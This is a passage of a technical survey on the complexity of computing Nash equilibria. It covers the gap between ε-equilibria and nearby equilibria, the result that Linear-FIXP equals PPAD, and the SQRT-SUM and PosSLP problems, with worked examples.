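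Each additional squaring adds one gate and doubles the number of bits in t:

| Squarings | Gates | t | Cost of the wrong choice | Distance from the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2^(−32) | 3.3 × 10^(−12) | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 2^(−1,024) | 4.6 × 10^(−311) | 1 |
| 20 | 22 | 2^(−1,048,576) | about 10^(−315,655) | 1 |

The payoff tables grow only polynomially with the number of gates. With 50 squarings, an ε small enough to rule out the wrong choice would take about 10^15 bits to write down. An algorithm that finds ε-equilibria in time polynomial in the bit length of ε would then need time exponential in the size of the game.

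This shows that the PPAD algorithm for ε-equilibria is not a method for finding a point close to an equilibrium. It does not prove that finding such a point is harder than PPAD, since another method might do it without going through ε-equilibria. Etessami and Yannakakis warn that confusing this problem with finding an ε-equilibrium could lead one to conclude, without justification, that SQRT-SUM is in NP.

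### The same effect with three players

Three players are enough to get a distance of almost 1. Etessami and Yannakakis return to the three-player game with probabilities t/120 and 2t/120, and give player 2 one new strategy and player 3 two new strategies, "new 1" and "new 2". Let L be a number larger than 1 and than any payoff in the old game, and let r be a large whole number. The payoffs are as follows:

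- Player 1 gets the old payoff if players 2 and 3 both use old strategies, and otherwise nothing.
- Player 2 gets L if both use new strategies, rL plus the old payoff if both use old ones, and otherwise nothing.
- Player 3 loses L if both use new strategies or both use old ones. In the old case player 3 also gets the old payoff. In the new case player 3 gets an extra 1 if the number of the new strategy matches player 1's choice.

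Player 2 wants to match player 3's type of strategy, old or new, and player 3 wants to avoid a match, so in equilibrium both must mix the two types. Player 2 is willing to mix only if player 3 uses new strategies about r times as often as old ones. With r = 1,000, player 3 uses new strategies at least 99.9% of the time.

The players still play the old equilibrium within their old strategies. Player 3 always prefers "new 2" to "new 1", since player 1 is twice as likely to choose 2. Moving all the probability from "new 2" to "new 1" lowers player 3's payoff by less than t and doesn't change anyone else's incentives. The result is an ε-equilibrium, with ε below t, that is at least 0.999 away from the only Nash equilibrium. Because r can have polynomially many digits, the distance can be exponentially close to 1.

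### Why two-player games are different

In the stag hunt, for small ε, every ε-equilibrium lies within about ε of one of the three equilibria. More generally, Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for every two-player game with rational payoffs and every δ > 0, there is an ε whose bit length is polynomial in the sizes of the game and δ, such that every ε-equilibrium lies within δ of a Nash equilibrium.

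Let x′ be an ε-equilibrium. Any strategy that x′ plays with probability above √ε must earn within √ε of the best response. Otherwise the player could move that probability to the best response and gain more than √ε · √ε = ε. A strategy is rare if x′ plays it with probability at most √ε.

Now round the probabilities in x′ to multiples of δ/2, and call the result y. Rounding is necessary because x′ itself might have a very long description. Look for a profile x and the smallest number z ≥ 0 such that

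- every probability in x is within δ/2 of the one in y,
- every rare strategy has probability at most z in x,
- each player's best response to x′ is also a best response to x, and all strategies that are not rare earn within z of it.

Each player's expected payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, so this is a linear program. The profile x′ with z = √ε meets all the conditions, so the smallest z is at most √ε. The smallest z is also a fraction with polynomially many bits, so it is either zero or at least 2^(−q) for some polynomial q. If we choose ε so that √ε is below 2^(−q), the smallest z must be zero.

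With z = 0, the profile x uses no rare strategies, and every strategy it uses is a best response. So x is a Nash equilibrium within δ/2 of y, and therefore within δ of x′.

With three players the program is no longer linear, and its smallest positive value can be doubly exponentially small.

### Does "almost" ever imply "near"?

In their earlier work on fixed points, Scarf and Robert Anderson seemed to disagree about this, but both were right because they were considering different situations. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that Scarf considered the step from weak to strong approximations non-constructive in general, while Anderson proved several theorems of the form "almost implies near".

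For any single continuous function F and any ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every point x with |F(x) − x| < δ is within ε of a fixed point. This is because the points at distance ε or more from every fixed point form a closed, bounded set, on which |F(x) − x| is continuous and positive. It therefore has a positive minimum there, which we can take as δ. Anderson showed that for a class of smooth functions, δ need only shrink in proportion to ε.

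Scarf was thinking of algorithms that can access F only by evaluating it. For such an algorithm, no finite number of evaluations guarantees a strong approximation, even if there is a known limit on how much F stretches distances. A weak approximation takes finitely many evaluations, although the number can be exponential.

Equilibrium problems lie between these extremes. An algorithm can read the whole payoff table, so it can approximate a Nash equilibrium in finite time. But each game has its own function, and the δ that works for one game may be far too large for another of similar size.

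A doubly exponentially small error can be enough to guarantee closeness. Etessami and colleagues prove this for *trembling hand perfect equilibria*, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that allows for players making mistakes. In an ε-perfect equilibrium, every pure strategy has positive probability, but only best responses may have a probability above ε. A trembling hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero. For some polynomial g in the size of the game, every ε-perfect equilibrium lies within δ of a trembling hand perfect one if

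ε ≤ δ^(2^g).

Such an ε would be exponentially long in binary, but a circuit can compute it by squaring δ only g times. Etessami and colleagues feed this number into an algebraic circuit whose fixed points are ε-perfect equilibria. Any point close enough to one of these fixed points is also close to a trembling hand perfect equilibrium, so approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium is in FIXPa. The problem is FIXPa-complete for three or more players, so it is no harder than approximating a Nash equilibrium, even though checking whether a given profile is trembling hand perfect is NP-hard.

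### Small regret and closeness in anonymous games

The distinction also matters in anonymous games, where payoffs depend only on how many of the other players choose each strategy. In October 2026, *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* classified both kinds of approximation for these games. The *regret* of a profile is the most that any player could gain by deviating. With n players and payoffs between 0 and 1, the results are:

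| Task | Strategies per player | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Regret at most n^(−a), for a fixed a between 0 and 1 | any fixed number | polynomial time |
| Regret at most 1/n | three | more than polynomial time, if End-of-Line takes exponential time |
| Regret at most 2^(−n^c), for a fixed rational c > 0 | two or three | PPAD-complete |
| Distance at most ε from an equilibrium, with ε in the input | three | FIXPa-complete |
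| Exact equilibrium | three | FIXP-complete |

The polynomial-time algorithm in the first row is due to earlier work by Cheng, Diakonikolas and Stewart.

For games with three strategies, finding a profile with even exponentially small regret is in PPAD, whereas finding one close to a true equilibrium is FIXPa-complete. The paper measures distance as the root mean square of the differences between the probabilities. When there are many players, one player's mistake adds little to this distance, but ε is part of the input, so it can be made small enough to compensate. The reduction turns a profile within ε of an equilibrium into a point within 16ε of a solution of the original circuit.

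### Which kind of approximation matters?

If an equilibrium is a situation that players have no good reason to leave, an ε-equilibrium may be enough. No real player would change strategy to gain 4.6 × 10^(−311). There are also well-established ways to look for ε-equilibria. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) suggests that path-following methods like Scarf's could be "reasonably practical" for finding them in games with several moves.

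Etessami and Yannakakis emphasise that equilibria are also used to predict what rational players will do. In the four-player game, the theory predicts that the fourth player chooses 2, but an ε-equilibrium can give the opposite answer. They compare this to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from its resting position. Etessami and colleagues call ε-equilibria in such games a "bad proxy" for anyone who wants the actual equilibrium.

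As a prediction of play, the exact equilibrium in this example also relies on the fourth player noticing a difference of 4.6 × 10^(−311). Someone who doubts that real players are that sensitive has little reason to trust it more than the ε-equilibrium.

That doubt does not arise when a fixed point describes a quantity rather than a choice. Suppose each member of a population has either no children or two, with probability ½ each. The probability x that a single member's line dies out satisfies x = ½ + x²/2, whose only solution is 1. The function on the right maps 0.9 to 0.905, so 0.9 is nearly a fixed point, but it differs from the true probability by 0.1.

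## Why does FIXP without multiplication equal PPAD?

Etessami and Yannakakis use *Linear-FIXP* to mean the part of FIXP whose algebraic circuits multiply only by rational constants, and they prove that it equals PPAD. Without products of variables, the domain splits into flat-sided pieces on which the function is linear. An exact fixed point then solves a linear system with short coefficients, and an algorithm can find it from a good enough weak approximation. Conversely, finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, and the equilibria are the fixed points of a function of this kind.

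### Many pieces but short numbers

A Linear-FIXP circuit can add, subtract, take maxima and minima, and multiply by rational constants. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023) point out in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* that the name is a little misleading, because max and min make the functions only piecewise linear. For example, min(2x, 2 − 2x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 50 times in a row takes about 150 gates and produces a zigzag with 2^50 straight pieces, each of which contains a fixed point.

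The pieces are known as *cells*. There may be far too many to list, but it is easy to find the cell of a given point. We go through the gates in order and write each one as a linear expression in the inputs. At a max gate, we compare the two incoming expressions at the point and keep the larger. The comparisons along the way describe the cell, and the expressions at the output gates give the function there:

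F(x) = Cx + c for all x with Ax ≤ b.

All the numbers in A, b, C and c have polynomially many bits. Doubling a whole number 50 times adds only 50 bits, unlike squaring it 50 times. A Turing machine can therefore evaluate F in polynomial time. F also stretches distances by at most a factor with polynomially many bits, since this holds within each cell and F is continuous across the borders. So finding a weak approximation is in PPAD.

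### From almost fixed to exactly fixed

Suppose we have a point y that F moves by at most ε. We find the cell of y and solve a linear program with the unknowns x and z:

minimise z subject to Ax ≤ b and |(Cx + c)_i − x_i| ≤ z for every coordinate i.

The point y with z = ε meets all the conditions, so the smallest z is at most ε. This minimum occurs at some corner of the region that the conditions define, and the corner's coordinates are short fractions. The smallest z is therefore either zero or at least 2^(−m), for some polynomially large m that we can compute in advance, as in the linear program for ε-equilibria of two-player games. If we chose ε below 2^(−m), the smallest z must be zero, and x is an exact fixed point.

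An example on [0, 1] shows why ε has to be so small:

F(x) = min(x + 1/100, 1 − x/4).

The two expressions are equal at x = 0.792, which separates the two cells. The only fixed point is 0.8. With ε = 0.02, the point 0.3 is a weak approximation, but the linear program for its cell has a minimum of z = 0.01, because F moves every point there by exactly 0.01. With ε below 0.01, every weak approximation lies in the other cell. One such point is 0.797, which F moves by 0.00375. That cell's linear program minimises z subject to x ≥ 0.792 and |1 − 5x/4| ≤ z, and its minimum is z = 0 at x = 0.8.

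This proves that Linear-FIXP is contained in PPAD and that every function in Linear-FIXP has a fixed point whose coordinates are short fractions.

### A function for equilibria that needs no division

For the converse, we need a piecewise-linear function whose fixed points are the equilibria of a two-player game. Nash's function isn't piecewise linear, even for two players. It compares the payoff of each pure strategy with the player's current average payoff, and computing that average requires multiplying the player's own probabilities by the opponent's. The function also uses division.

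Etessami and Yannakakis use another function. For each player, let x_j be the probability of pure strategy j and let v_j be its expected payoff against the other players' strategies. The function replaces x_j by

max(x_j + v_j − t, 0),

where t is the one number that makes the player's new probabilities add up to 1. Geometrically, this adds the payoffs to the probabilities and then projects the result to the nearest valid mixed strategy.

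At a fixed point, v_j = t for every strategy with positive probability and v_j ≤ t for every other strategy, which is the condition for an equilibrium, with t as the player's expected payoff. Conversely, if x is an equilibrium in which the player's payoff is r, then choosing t = r leaves all the probabilities unchanged. They still add up to 1, so r is the correct t, and x is a fixed point.

To compute t, sort the n numbers x_j + v_j into decreasing order, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_n. Then

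t = max over l of (z₁ + … + z_l − 1)/l.

The numbers max(z_j − t, 0) add up to 1, so the first l differences z_j − t add up to at most 1. Rearranging gives t ≥ (z₁ + … + z_l − 1)/l for every l, with equality when l is the number of entries above t.

A circuit can sort with a *sorting network*, a fixed sequence of steps that each replace two numbers with their maximum and minimum. Dividing by l is multiplication by the constant 1/l. Products of variables therefore appear only in the payoffs v_j. A two-player game has no such products, because v_j is linear in the opponent's probabilities, so finding a two-player equilibrium is in Linear-FIXP. Every problem in PPAD reduces to finding such an equilibrium, so all of PPAD is in Linear-FIXP.

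### The stag hunt again

For a player with two strategies, the function adds half the difference between their payoffs to the probability of the first one, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. In the stag hunt, let the hunters choose the stag with probabilities p and q. The stag earns the first hunter 8q and the hare earns 1, so the function sends

p to p + 4q − ½ and q to q + 4p − ½,

with both results cut off at 0 and 1. If both hunters start at ½, they both move to 1, whereas Nash's function moves them to 0.8.

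Each coordinate can be cut off at 0, cut off at 1 or left alone, which gives up to nine cells. Suppose an algorithm has found the point (0.13, 0.12), which the function maps to (0.11, 0.14). Neither coordinate is cut off, so the linear program for this cell minimises z subject to |4q − ½| ≤ z and |4p − ½| ≤ z. The minimum is z = 0 at p = q = 1/8, which is the mixed equilibrium.

Compare this with the three-player game whose only equilibrium involves √13. If x, y and z are again the probabilities of playing A, the function sends

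x to x + (y(2 − z) − 1)/2,

y to y + ((1 − x)(1 − z) − z)/2,

z to z + (3xy − 1)/2,

again with cut-offs at 0 and 1. Every line now contains a product of two variables, and the only fixed point is irrational.

### Pairwise games and simple stochastic games

Some games with three or more players avoid such products. In a *polymatrix game*, each player plays a two-player game against every other player, using the same strategy in every game, and receives the sum of the payoffs. The expected payoff of a pure strategy is then a sum of linear terms, one for each opponent. The projection function is therefore piecewise linear for any number of players, so finding an exact equilibrium is in PPAD. If the payoffs are rational, the game has a rational equilibrium.

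Another example is the *simple stochastic game*, which Anne Condon introduced to computer science. A token moves along the edges of a directed graph until it reaches one of two end nodes, 0 or 1. At some nodes chance picks the next edge, with given rational probabilities. At others player 1 picks it and tries to reach node 1, and at the rest player 2 picks it and tries to prevent this. Let x_u be the probability of reaching node 1 from node u if both play optimally. This value is

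- the average of the next nodes' values, weighted by their probabilities, if chance moves at u,
- the largest of the next nodes' values if player 1 moves,
- the smallest if player 2 moves.

These equations form a fixed-point problem in Linear-FIXP, but they can have too many solutions. If a node of player 1 and a node of player 2 lead only to each other, the equations only require their values to be equal, although both true values are 0. Condon fixes this by sending the token to node 0 with a small probability δ at every step. This makes the function a contraction, so it has only one fixed point. If δ is small enough, the values change very little, and because the original values are short fractions, rounding recovers them.

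Weak approximations with moderate errors are easy to find here but of little use. One method starts with the value 0 everywhere except at node 1 and applies the function repeatedly. No value ever falls, and n values between 0 and 1 can rise by at most n in total, so after at most n/ε rounds there must be one in which no value rises by more than ε. This gives a weak approximation, but it may be far from the true values. The proof of membership in PPAD relies on exponentially small errors, for which this method would take exponentially many rounds.

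### Two variables are enough

Binary search can find a fixed point of a one-variable Linear-FIXP function in polynomial time. F(x) − x is at least zero at the left end of the interval and at most zero at the right end, so one can repeatedly halve the interval and keep a half that contains a fixed point. Mehta (2014), in *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard*, proved that Linear-FIXP functions of two variables are enough to express every problem in PPAD.

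Mehta starts from a PPAD-hard problem in which a Boolean circuit gives each point of a 2^n by 2^n grid one of three colours, and the task is to find a small square with all three. For inputs that are exactly 0 or 1, a piecewise-linear circuit can compute AND, OR and NOT as min(a, b), max(a, b) and 1 − a. Extracting those bits from a real coordinate is harder, because a bit jumps from 0 to 1 and the circuit can compute only continuous functions, so its bits are wrong near the jumps. Mehta's circuit samples several nearby points so that the few bad ones cannot create a false fixed point.

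Mehta then uses linear programming to turn these circuits into two-player games. This gives a simpler proof that finding a two-player equilibrium is PPAD-hard, without the small games that earlier proofs used to simulate individual gates.

### What multiplication adds

Multiplying variables can make every fixed point irrational, and repeated squaring can produce rational fixed points, such as 2^(−2^50), that are too long to write down. Either is enough to keep the exact problem out of PPAD.

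One could try to avoid multiplication by replacing the function with a piecewise-linear one. For example, F(x) = 1 − x²/2 has the fixed point √3 − 1 ≈ 0.7321. Connecting its values at multiples of 0.1 with straight lines gives a function with the fixed point 128/175 ≈ 0.7314. As the grid gets finer, the new function's exact fixed point becomes a better weak approximation for the original function, but Etessami and Yannakakis warn that it may not be a good strong one.

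A problem may not need multiplication even if one formulation of it multiplies variables. For two-player games, Nash's function multiplies variables but the projection function does not. In market problems, a buyer's budget constraint multiplies unknown prices by unknown quantities, but it becomes linear if we replace the quantity of each good with the amount of money spent on it. Eaves used this change of variables in 1976 to find exact equilibria of markets in which each buyer's utility is a linear function of the goods received. To show that finding exact solutions to a problem is not in PPAD, one needs instances whose solutions are all irrational or too long to write in polynomially many bits.

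### Solving optimisation problems inside a circuit

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues turned Linear-FIXP into a general tool for proving that exact problems are in PPAD. Many existence proofs let every player choose a best response and then look for a fixed point. A best response is the solution of an optimisation problem, and it can jump. In the stag hunt, it changes from the hare to the stag as q passes 1/8. A piecewise-linear circuit cannot compute such a jump, but it only has to be correct at its fixed points. For example, add a variable μ between 0 and 1 and require

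μ = min(1, max(0, μ + s)).

If s is positive, the only solution is μ = 1. If s is negative, the only solution is μ = 0. If s is zero, any μ between 0 and 1 is a solution.

The *linear-OPT-gate* uses such variables to minimise a convex function f(x) subject to constraints a_i · x ≤ b_i, where the a_i are the rows of a matrix A. It has one variable μ_i for each constraint, with s = a_i · x − b_i, so μ_i is 1 if x violates the constraint and 0 if x satisfies it with room to spare. The gate also requires

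x = Π(x − ε∇f(x) − Aᵀμ),

where ∇f is the gradient of f and Π cuts every coordinate off at some large bound ±R. The gradient pulls x towards lower values of f, but only with the small weight ε, while violated constraints push x back with full weight. If ε is small enough, x cannot come to rest at a point that violates a constraint. At a point that satisfies them all, the forces balance only if the point is optimal.

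In the stag hunt, the first hunter maximises p(8q − 1) subject to 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. Let q = ½, ε = 0.1 and R = 2, and let μ be the multiplier for the constraint p ≤ 1. The gate requires p = p + 0.3 − μ, so μ = 0.3. Since μ is strictly between 0 and 1, p must be exactly 1, which is the best response. With ε = 1, the 0.3 would become 3, but μ can be at most 1, so p would end up at the bound R = 2. We have to choose ε without knowing q, but 8q − 1 is never more than 7, so ε = 0.1 always works.

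With one gate for each hunter, the fixed points of the circuit are the equilibria of the game. The same construction places all two-player games in PPAD without Lemke and Howson's labels or rounding. With three players, the gradient contains products of the other players' probabilities, so a piecewise-linear circuit cannot compute it. In 2021, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues had built a similar gate for FIXP, which needs multiplication because it replaces the constant ε with a factor that depends on x.

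The inputs to a linear-OPT-gate may change the numbers b_i and the function f, but not the matrix A. Otherwise the gate could minimise x subject to ax ≥ 1 for a variable a between 1 and 2, which would compute 1/a. A circuit could then compute 2/y on the interval [1, 2]. The only fixed point of this function is √2, but functions in Linear-FIXP always have a rational fixed point.

One application is to auctions for buyers with limited budgets. Each buyer takes part in several second-price auctions at once and scales all bids down by the same factor to stay within budget. A *pacing equilibrium* is a set of scaling factors and a division of the goods that satisfy the auction rules and every buyer's budget. An earlier proof that finding one is in PPAD used approximate equilibria of approximate auctions and rounded them in two stages. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues instead use a linear program for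 each buyer to determine how much that buyer spends in each auction, and obtain the scaling factors from one further fixed-point equation. If buyers require a minimum average return on their spending instead of having budgets, some instances have only irrational pacing equilibria. For that version, the 2021 gate can be used to prove that the exact problem is in FIXP.

### Piecewise-linear circuits as a definition of PPAD

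Some recent papers use this form of PPAD as its definition. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defines PPAD as the class of total search problems that reduce to finding an exact fixed point of a piecewise-linear circuit on a cube. The definition does not require solutions to be efficiently checkable, because checking whether a given profile is a proper equilibrium is NP-hard.

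A *proper equilibrium* is a limit of profiles in which players make mistakes, but costly mistakes are much rarer than cheap ones. In each of these profiles, every pure strategy has positive probability, and a worse strategy has at most ε times the probability of a better one. In a game with many successive moves, a player can have exponentially many pure strategies. Zhang and colleagues therefore impose a similar condition on sequences of a player's own moves. If the best payoff available with sequence σ is lower than with sequence σ′, the probabilities must satisfy

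x(σ) ≤ ε · x(σ′).

These are linear constraints that apply only when a comparison has a particular outcome, and the linear-OPT-gate can handle them because ε is a constant. The circuit must also compute the expected payoffs. For two players these are linear, so the circuit is piecewise linear and the problem is in PPAD. For three or more players they contain products, and the same construction places the problem in FIXPa. Each problem is also complete for its class. To get close to the limit, an ε with polynomially many bits is small enough for two players, while the proof for three or more uses a doubly exponentially small ε.

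Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, work with the cells directly. A *quasi-strict equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in which players use all of their best responses, and every two-player game has one. Hansen and Nie first prove this with a continuous function that, like Nash's, uses division to make the probabilities add up to 1. To show membership in PPAD, they replace this step with projection to the nearest mixed strategy, which makes the function piecewise linear. They then give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses linear comparisons to find the cell containing any given point.

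## What would follow if three-player equilibria were in PPAD?

If finding a point close to a three-player equilibrium (strong approximation) were in PPAD, two open problems about comparing numbers would be in both NP and coNP. The first is to decide whether a sum of square roots is at most a given integer, and the second is to decide whether a short arithmetic circuit computes a positive integer. Nobody knows how to give short proofs of the answers to either problem. This consequence is the main evidence, though not a proof, that strong approximation lies outside PPAD.

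### Sums of square roots

In the SQRT-SUM problem, the input consists of positive integers d₁, …, d_n and k, and the question is whether

√d₁ + √d₂ + … + √d_n ≤ k.

SQRT-SUM comes up whenever a program compares lengths, because the distance between two points with integer coordinates is the square root of an integer. Etessami and Yannakakis point out that even checking that a given tour through points in the plane is no longer than k means solving SQRT-SUM.

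Two such sums can be very close without being equal. For example,

√10 + √11 ≈ 6.47890 and √5 + √18 ≈ 6.47871.

Both sums are 6.479 to three decimal places. With so few roots, we can also compare them exactly. Squaring both sides and cancelling reduces the comparison to √110 versus 1 + √90. Squaring and cancelling again gives 19 versus 2√90, and a third squaring gives 361 versus 360, so the first sum is larger.

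With many roots, squaring creates new roots faster than it removes old ones, but a product can remove them all at once. Take √3 + √20 + √23, which is about 11.00002, and let k = 11. If we multiply the eight numbers 11 ± √3 ± √20 ± √23, all the roots cancel and the result is the integer −359. In general there are 2^n factors, none of them larger than M = k + √d₁ + … + √d_n. A non-zero integer has size at least 1, so if the sum differs from k, then

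|√d₁ + … + √d_n − k| ≥ M^(−(2^n − 1)).

(If one of the other factors happens to be zero, a product of fewer factors gives the same bound.)

For 100 roots and M = 1,000, this guarantees that about 4 × 10^30 decimal places are enough. Nobody knows whether any instance needs nearly that many. If polynomially many digits were always enough, SQRT-SUM would be in P, since square roots can be computed to that precision in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (2026) dates the problem to 1976 and notes that there is still no known polynomial-time algorithm, or even a proof that it is in NP.

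### Signs of huge integers

PosSLP is the problem of deciding whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications computes a positive integer. The leading digits are not enough for this problem. For example, 2^(2^50) + 1 and 2^(2^50) each have a small circuit, but they agree in roughly their first 10^15 bits.

Remainders are much easier to compute. To find the remainder of the output modulo 11, we can run the whole circuit modulo 11, so no number gets long. Remainders modulo random primes give a fast randomised test of whether the output is zero. But they do not directly show its sign, since 7 and −4 have the same remainder modulo 11.

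PosSLP matters because it measures what a computer would gain from being able to add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare rational numbers in one step each, however long the numbers are. Etessami and Yannakakis cite a theorem of Allender, Bürgisser, Kjeldgaard-Pedersen and Miltersen that such a computer can answer in polynomial time exactly the yes-or-no questions that an ordinary computer can answer in polynomial time with a subroutine for PosSLP. The ordinary computer simulates the one-step arithmetic by storing each number as two circuits, one for the numerator and one for the denominator. It never evaluates the circuits, and calls the subroutine when it needs to know whether a number is positive. Conversely, a computer with one-step arithmetic can solve PosSLP by evaluating the given circuit gate by gate.

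This machine can also solve SQRT-SUM quickly, as *Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (2025) notes. Each time we apply the function x/2 + 1/x, whose fixed point is √2, the number of correct digits roughly doubles. Starting from 1, 50 applications take 150 arithmetic operations and give hundreds of trillions of correct digits. The same method works for other roots and reaches the precision in the bound above after polynomially many operations. A single comparison of two huge integers then gives the answer, so SQRT-SUM reduces to PosSLP.

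### Turning a comparison into a game

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that both problems reduce to finding out roughly how often a player uses one particular strategy.

For PosSLP, let N be the output of the circuit. They replace N by 2N − 1, which is positive if N is positive and negative otherwise. They then write 2N − 1 as a difference P − Q of two positive integers, each computed by a short circuit. For example, if N = 2 · 2 − 4 = 0, then P = 8 and Q = 9. After scaling, the reduction from circuits to three-player games gives a game with only one equilibrium, in which player 1 plays two of its strategies with probabilities proportional to P and Q. They then add the fourth player from the earlier example, who receives a payoff for matching player 1. In the only equilibrium of the new game, the fourth player chooses the first strategy with probability 1 if N is positive and with probability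 0 if it is not.

For SQRT-SUM, the polynomial game of Bubelis can produce the roots directly. Choose a whole number R that is larger than k and larger than the sum of the roots. A gate with the polynomial

z² − d/R²

has the value √d/R, which lies between 0 and 1. For √3 + √20 + √23 and k = 11, we can take R = 12. The three root gates have the values 0.14434, 0.37268 and 0.39965, and two addition gates bring the total to 0.916668. One more gate holds the constant 11/12 ≈ 0.916667. With six gates, player 1 plays the strategies for the total and the constant with probabilities of about 0.01527780 and 0.01527778. The fourth player gains only 2.5 × 10^(−8) by picking the right one, but in equilibrium does so with probability 1.

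A tie would leave the fourth player indifferent, so the equilibrium would no longer be unique. Ties are easy to detect beforehand, because a sum of square roots of positive integers is a whole number only if each root is a whole number.

For any ε > 0, even an exponentially small one, Etessami and Yannakakis construct three-player games with a unique equilibrium in which a certain strategy has probability either 0 or at least 1 − ε. Telling the two cases apart is as hard as SQRT-SUM and PosSLP.

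Even a very rough approximation is therefore hard to find. Suppose an algorithm could approximate this probability to within 0.49, and let ε = 0.01. Its answer is at most 0.49 if the true probability is 0, and at least 0.5 if the true probability is at least 0.99. Always answering ½ gives an error of at most ½, but guaranteeing any constant error below ½ is enough to solve both problems.

Etessami and Yannakakis prove similar results for a player's equilibrium payoff and for equilibrium prices. In an exchange economy with a unique equilibrium and prices that add up to 1, it is hard to tell whether a good's price is very close to 0 or very close to 1.

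### Known supports and distant bits

In the four-player game, the supports determine the answer, because the fourth player uses only one strategy. One might hope that knowing the supports always helps as much as it does with two players.

Etessami and Yannakakis show that it is SQRT-SUM-hard and PosSLP-hard to tell whether a given strategy has an equilibrium probability below ε or above 1 − ε. This holds even for three-player games with a unique equilibrium in which every player uses every strategy.

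A formula shows how a fully mixed equilibrium can hide the answer. Let D = 2N − 1, which is a non-zero integer. The number

½ + D / (2√(D² + 0.01))

is always strictly between 0 and 1, but it is above 0.99 if D is positive and below 0.01 if D is negative. An algebraic circuit can compute it, so it can appear, scaled down, as a probability in a fully mixed equilibrium. The result of Etessami and Yannakakis is stronger, because there the probability itself is close to 0 or 1, without any scaling.

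They also prove that computing a bit far into the binary expansion of an equilibrium probability is #P-hard, even when the equilibrium is unique. #P is the class of counting problems such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula. Each is at least as hard as the corresponding NP problem.

A small example shows how one number can contain a count. Suppose two people can each do either of two jobs. Let 10 stand for the first job and 100 for the second, and multiply one sum for each person:

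(10 + 100) · (10 + 100) = 12,100.

Since 10 · 100 = 1,000, the 2 in the thousands place is the number of ways to give the two people different jobs. With n people and n jobs, we replace 10 and 100 with widely spaced powers of 2, which repeated squaring produces with few gates, and include in each person's sum only the jobs that person can do. The count then appears in a block of bits that can be exponentially far into the product's binary expansion. Counting such assignments is a standard #P-complete problem.

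This hardness result assumes that the input gives the bit's position in binary, so 50 bits are enough to specify bit number 10^15. It does not imply that FIXPpc is #P-hard, because an algorithm for a FIXPpc problem may take time polynomial in the number of bits of the solution it computes.

### From PPAD to short proofs

If strong approximation of equilibria were in PPAD, it would reduce to End-of-Line. PosSLP would then have short proofs, by an argument much like Megiddo's about TFNP and NP-hardness.

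To prove that a circuit computes a positive integer, or that it does not, someone could hand over a solution x of the End-of-Line instance for the four-player game and an error of ¼. We would check it as follows:

1. Build the game from the circuit and the End-of-Line instance from the game.
2. Run the successor and predecessor circuits to confirm that x is a solution.
3. Convert x into a point close to an equilibrium, and look at how often the fourth player chooses the first strategy. If the probability is above ½, the integer is positive. If it is below ½, the integer is not positive.

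All of this takes polynomial time. Because the game has only one equilibrium, every valid x leads to the same answer. Both "yes" and "no" answers would therefore have short proofs, which would put PosSLP in both NP and coNP. The same argument works for SQRT-SUM.

We would not need to check that the point is close to an equilibrium, since the reduction would guarantee it. The argument would also work if strong approximation reduced to some other problem in TFNP, because it uses nothing special about paths in graphs.

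### The best bounds so far

Allender and colleagues placed PosSLP and SQRT-SUM in the *counting hierarchy*, which lies inside PSPACE. Its first level is PP, the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether more than half of an exponentially large set of cases have some easily checked property. PP contains NP. Each further level is PP with the level below as a subroutine, and the original proof put both problems on the fourth level.

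In September 2026, Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, brought them down to the second level with a proof that ChatGPT wrote almost entirely. More precisely, both problems are in

BPP^PP ∩ P^(NP^PP).

The first of these classes contains the problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a subroutine for PP. The second contains those that a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a subroutine for NP^PP, the version of NP in which the checker may use a subroutine for PP.

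The proof recovers the sign of a huge integer from its remainders. It uses a family of identities, of which a small case is

1/3 − 2/4 + 1/5 = 1/30.

Multiply both sides by an integer Z, and drop the whole-number part of each term on the left. This requires only the remainders of Z modulo 3, 4 and 5, and changes the total by a whole number. The new total is therefore a whole number plus Z/30. For Z = 7 it is

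1/3 + 2/4 + 2/5 = 1 + 7/30,

and for Z = −7 it is

2/3 + 2/4 + 3/5 = 2 − 7/30.

When Z is small compared with 30, the total is slightly above a whole number if Z is positive and slightly below a whole number if Z is negative. An integer with exponentially many bits needs an identity with exponentially many terms, and the PP subroutine can add them up. The distance from the whole number may then be far too small to detect, so the algorithm looks for a power of 2 that scales it up enough.

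*Convexity is overrated* (Pak, November 2026) used this bound as the most recent one for PosSLP. The bound does not put either problem in NP. Meiburg also considers whether SQRT-SUM might have short certificates that a randomised algorithm can check, but leaves the question open.

Hardly any lower bounds are known. Etessami and Yannakakis knew of no result showing that either problem is harder than P. *How (and when) can you fit examples to logic-based hypothesis classes* (2026) notes that SQRT-SUM is not even known to be P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in P.

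### How strong is the argument?

The argument is conditional, because SQRT-SUM and PosSLP may be in both NP and coNP, or even in P. An unconditional proof that strong approximation is outside PPAD would also prove that P and PSPACE differ, which is a major open problem. This is because strong approximation is in PSPACE, so if P were equal to PSPACE, it would have a polynomial-time algorithm and would be in PPAD.

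The consequence for PosSLP matters more than the one for SQRT-SUM. A better bound on how close two different sums of square roots can be might put SQRT-SUM in P. No such bound can help with PosSLP, because we already know that two short circuits can compute different integers that agree in their first 10^15 bits. An efficient algorithm for PosSLP would have to determine the sign some other way.

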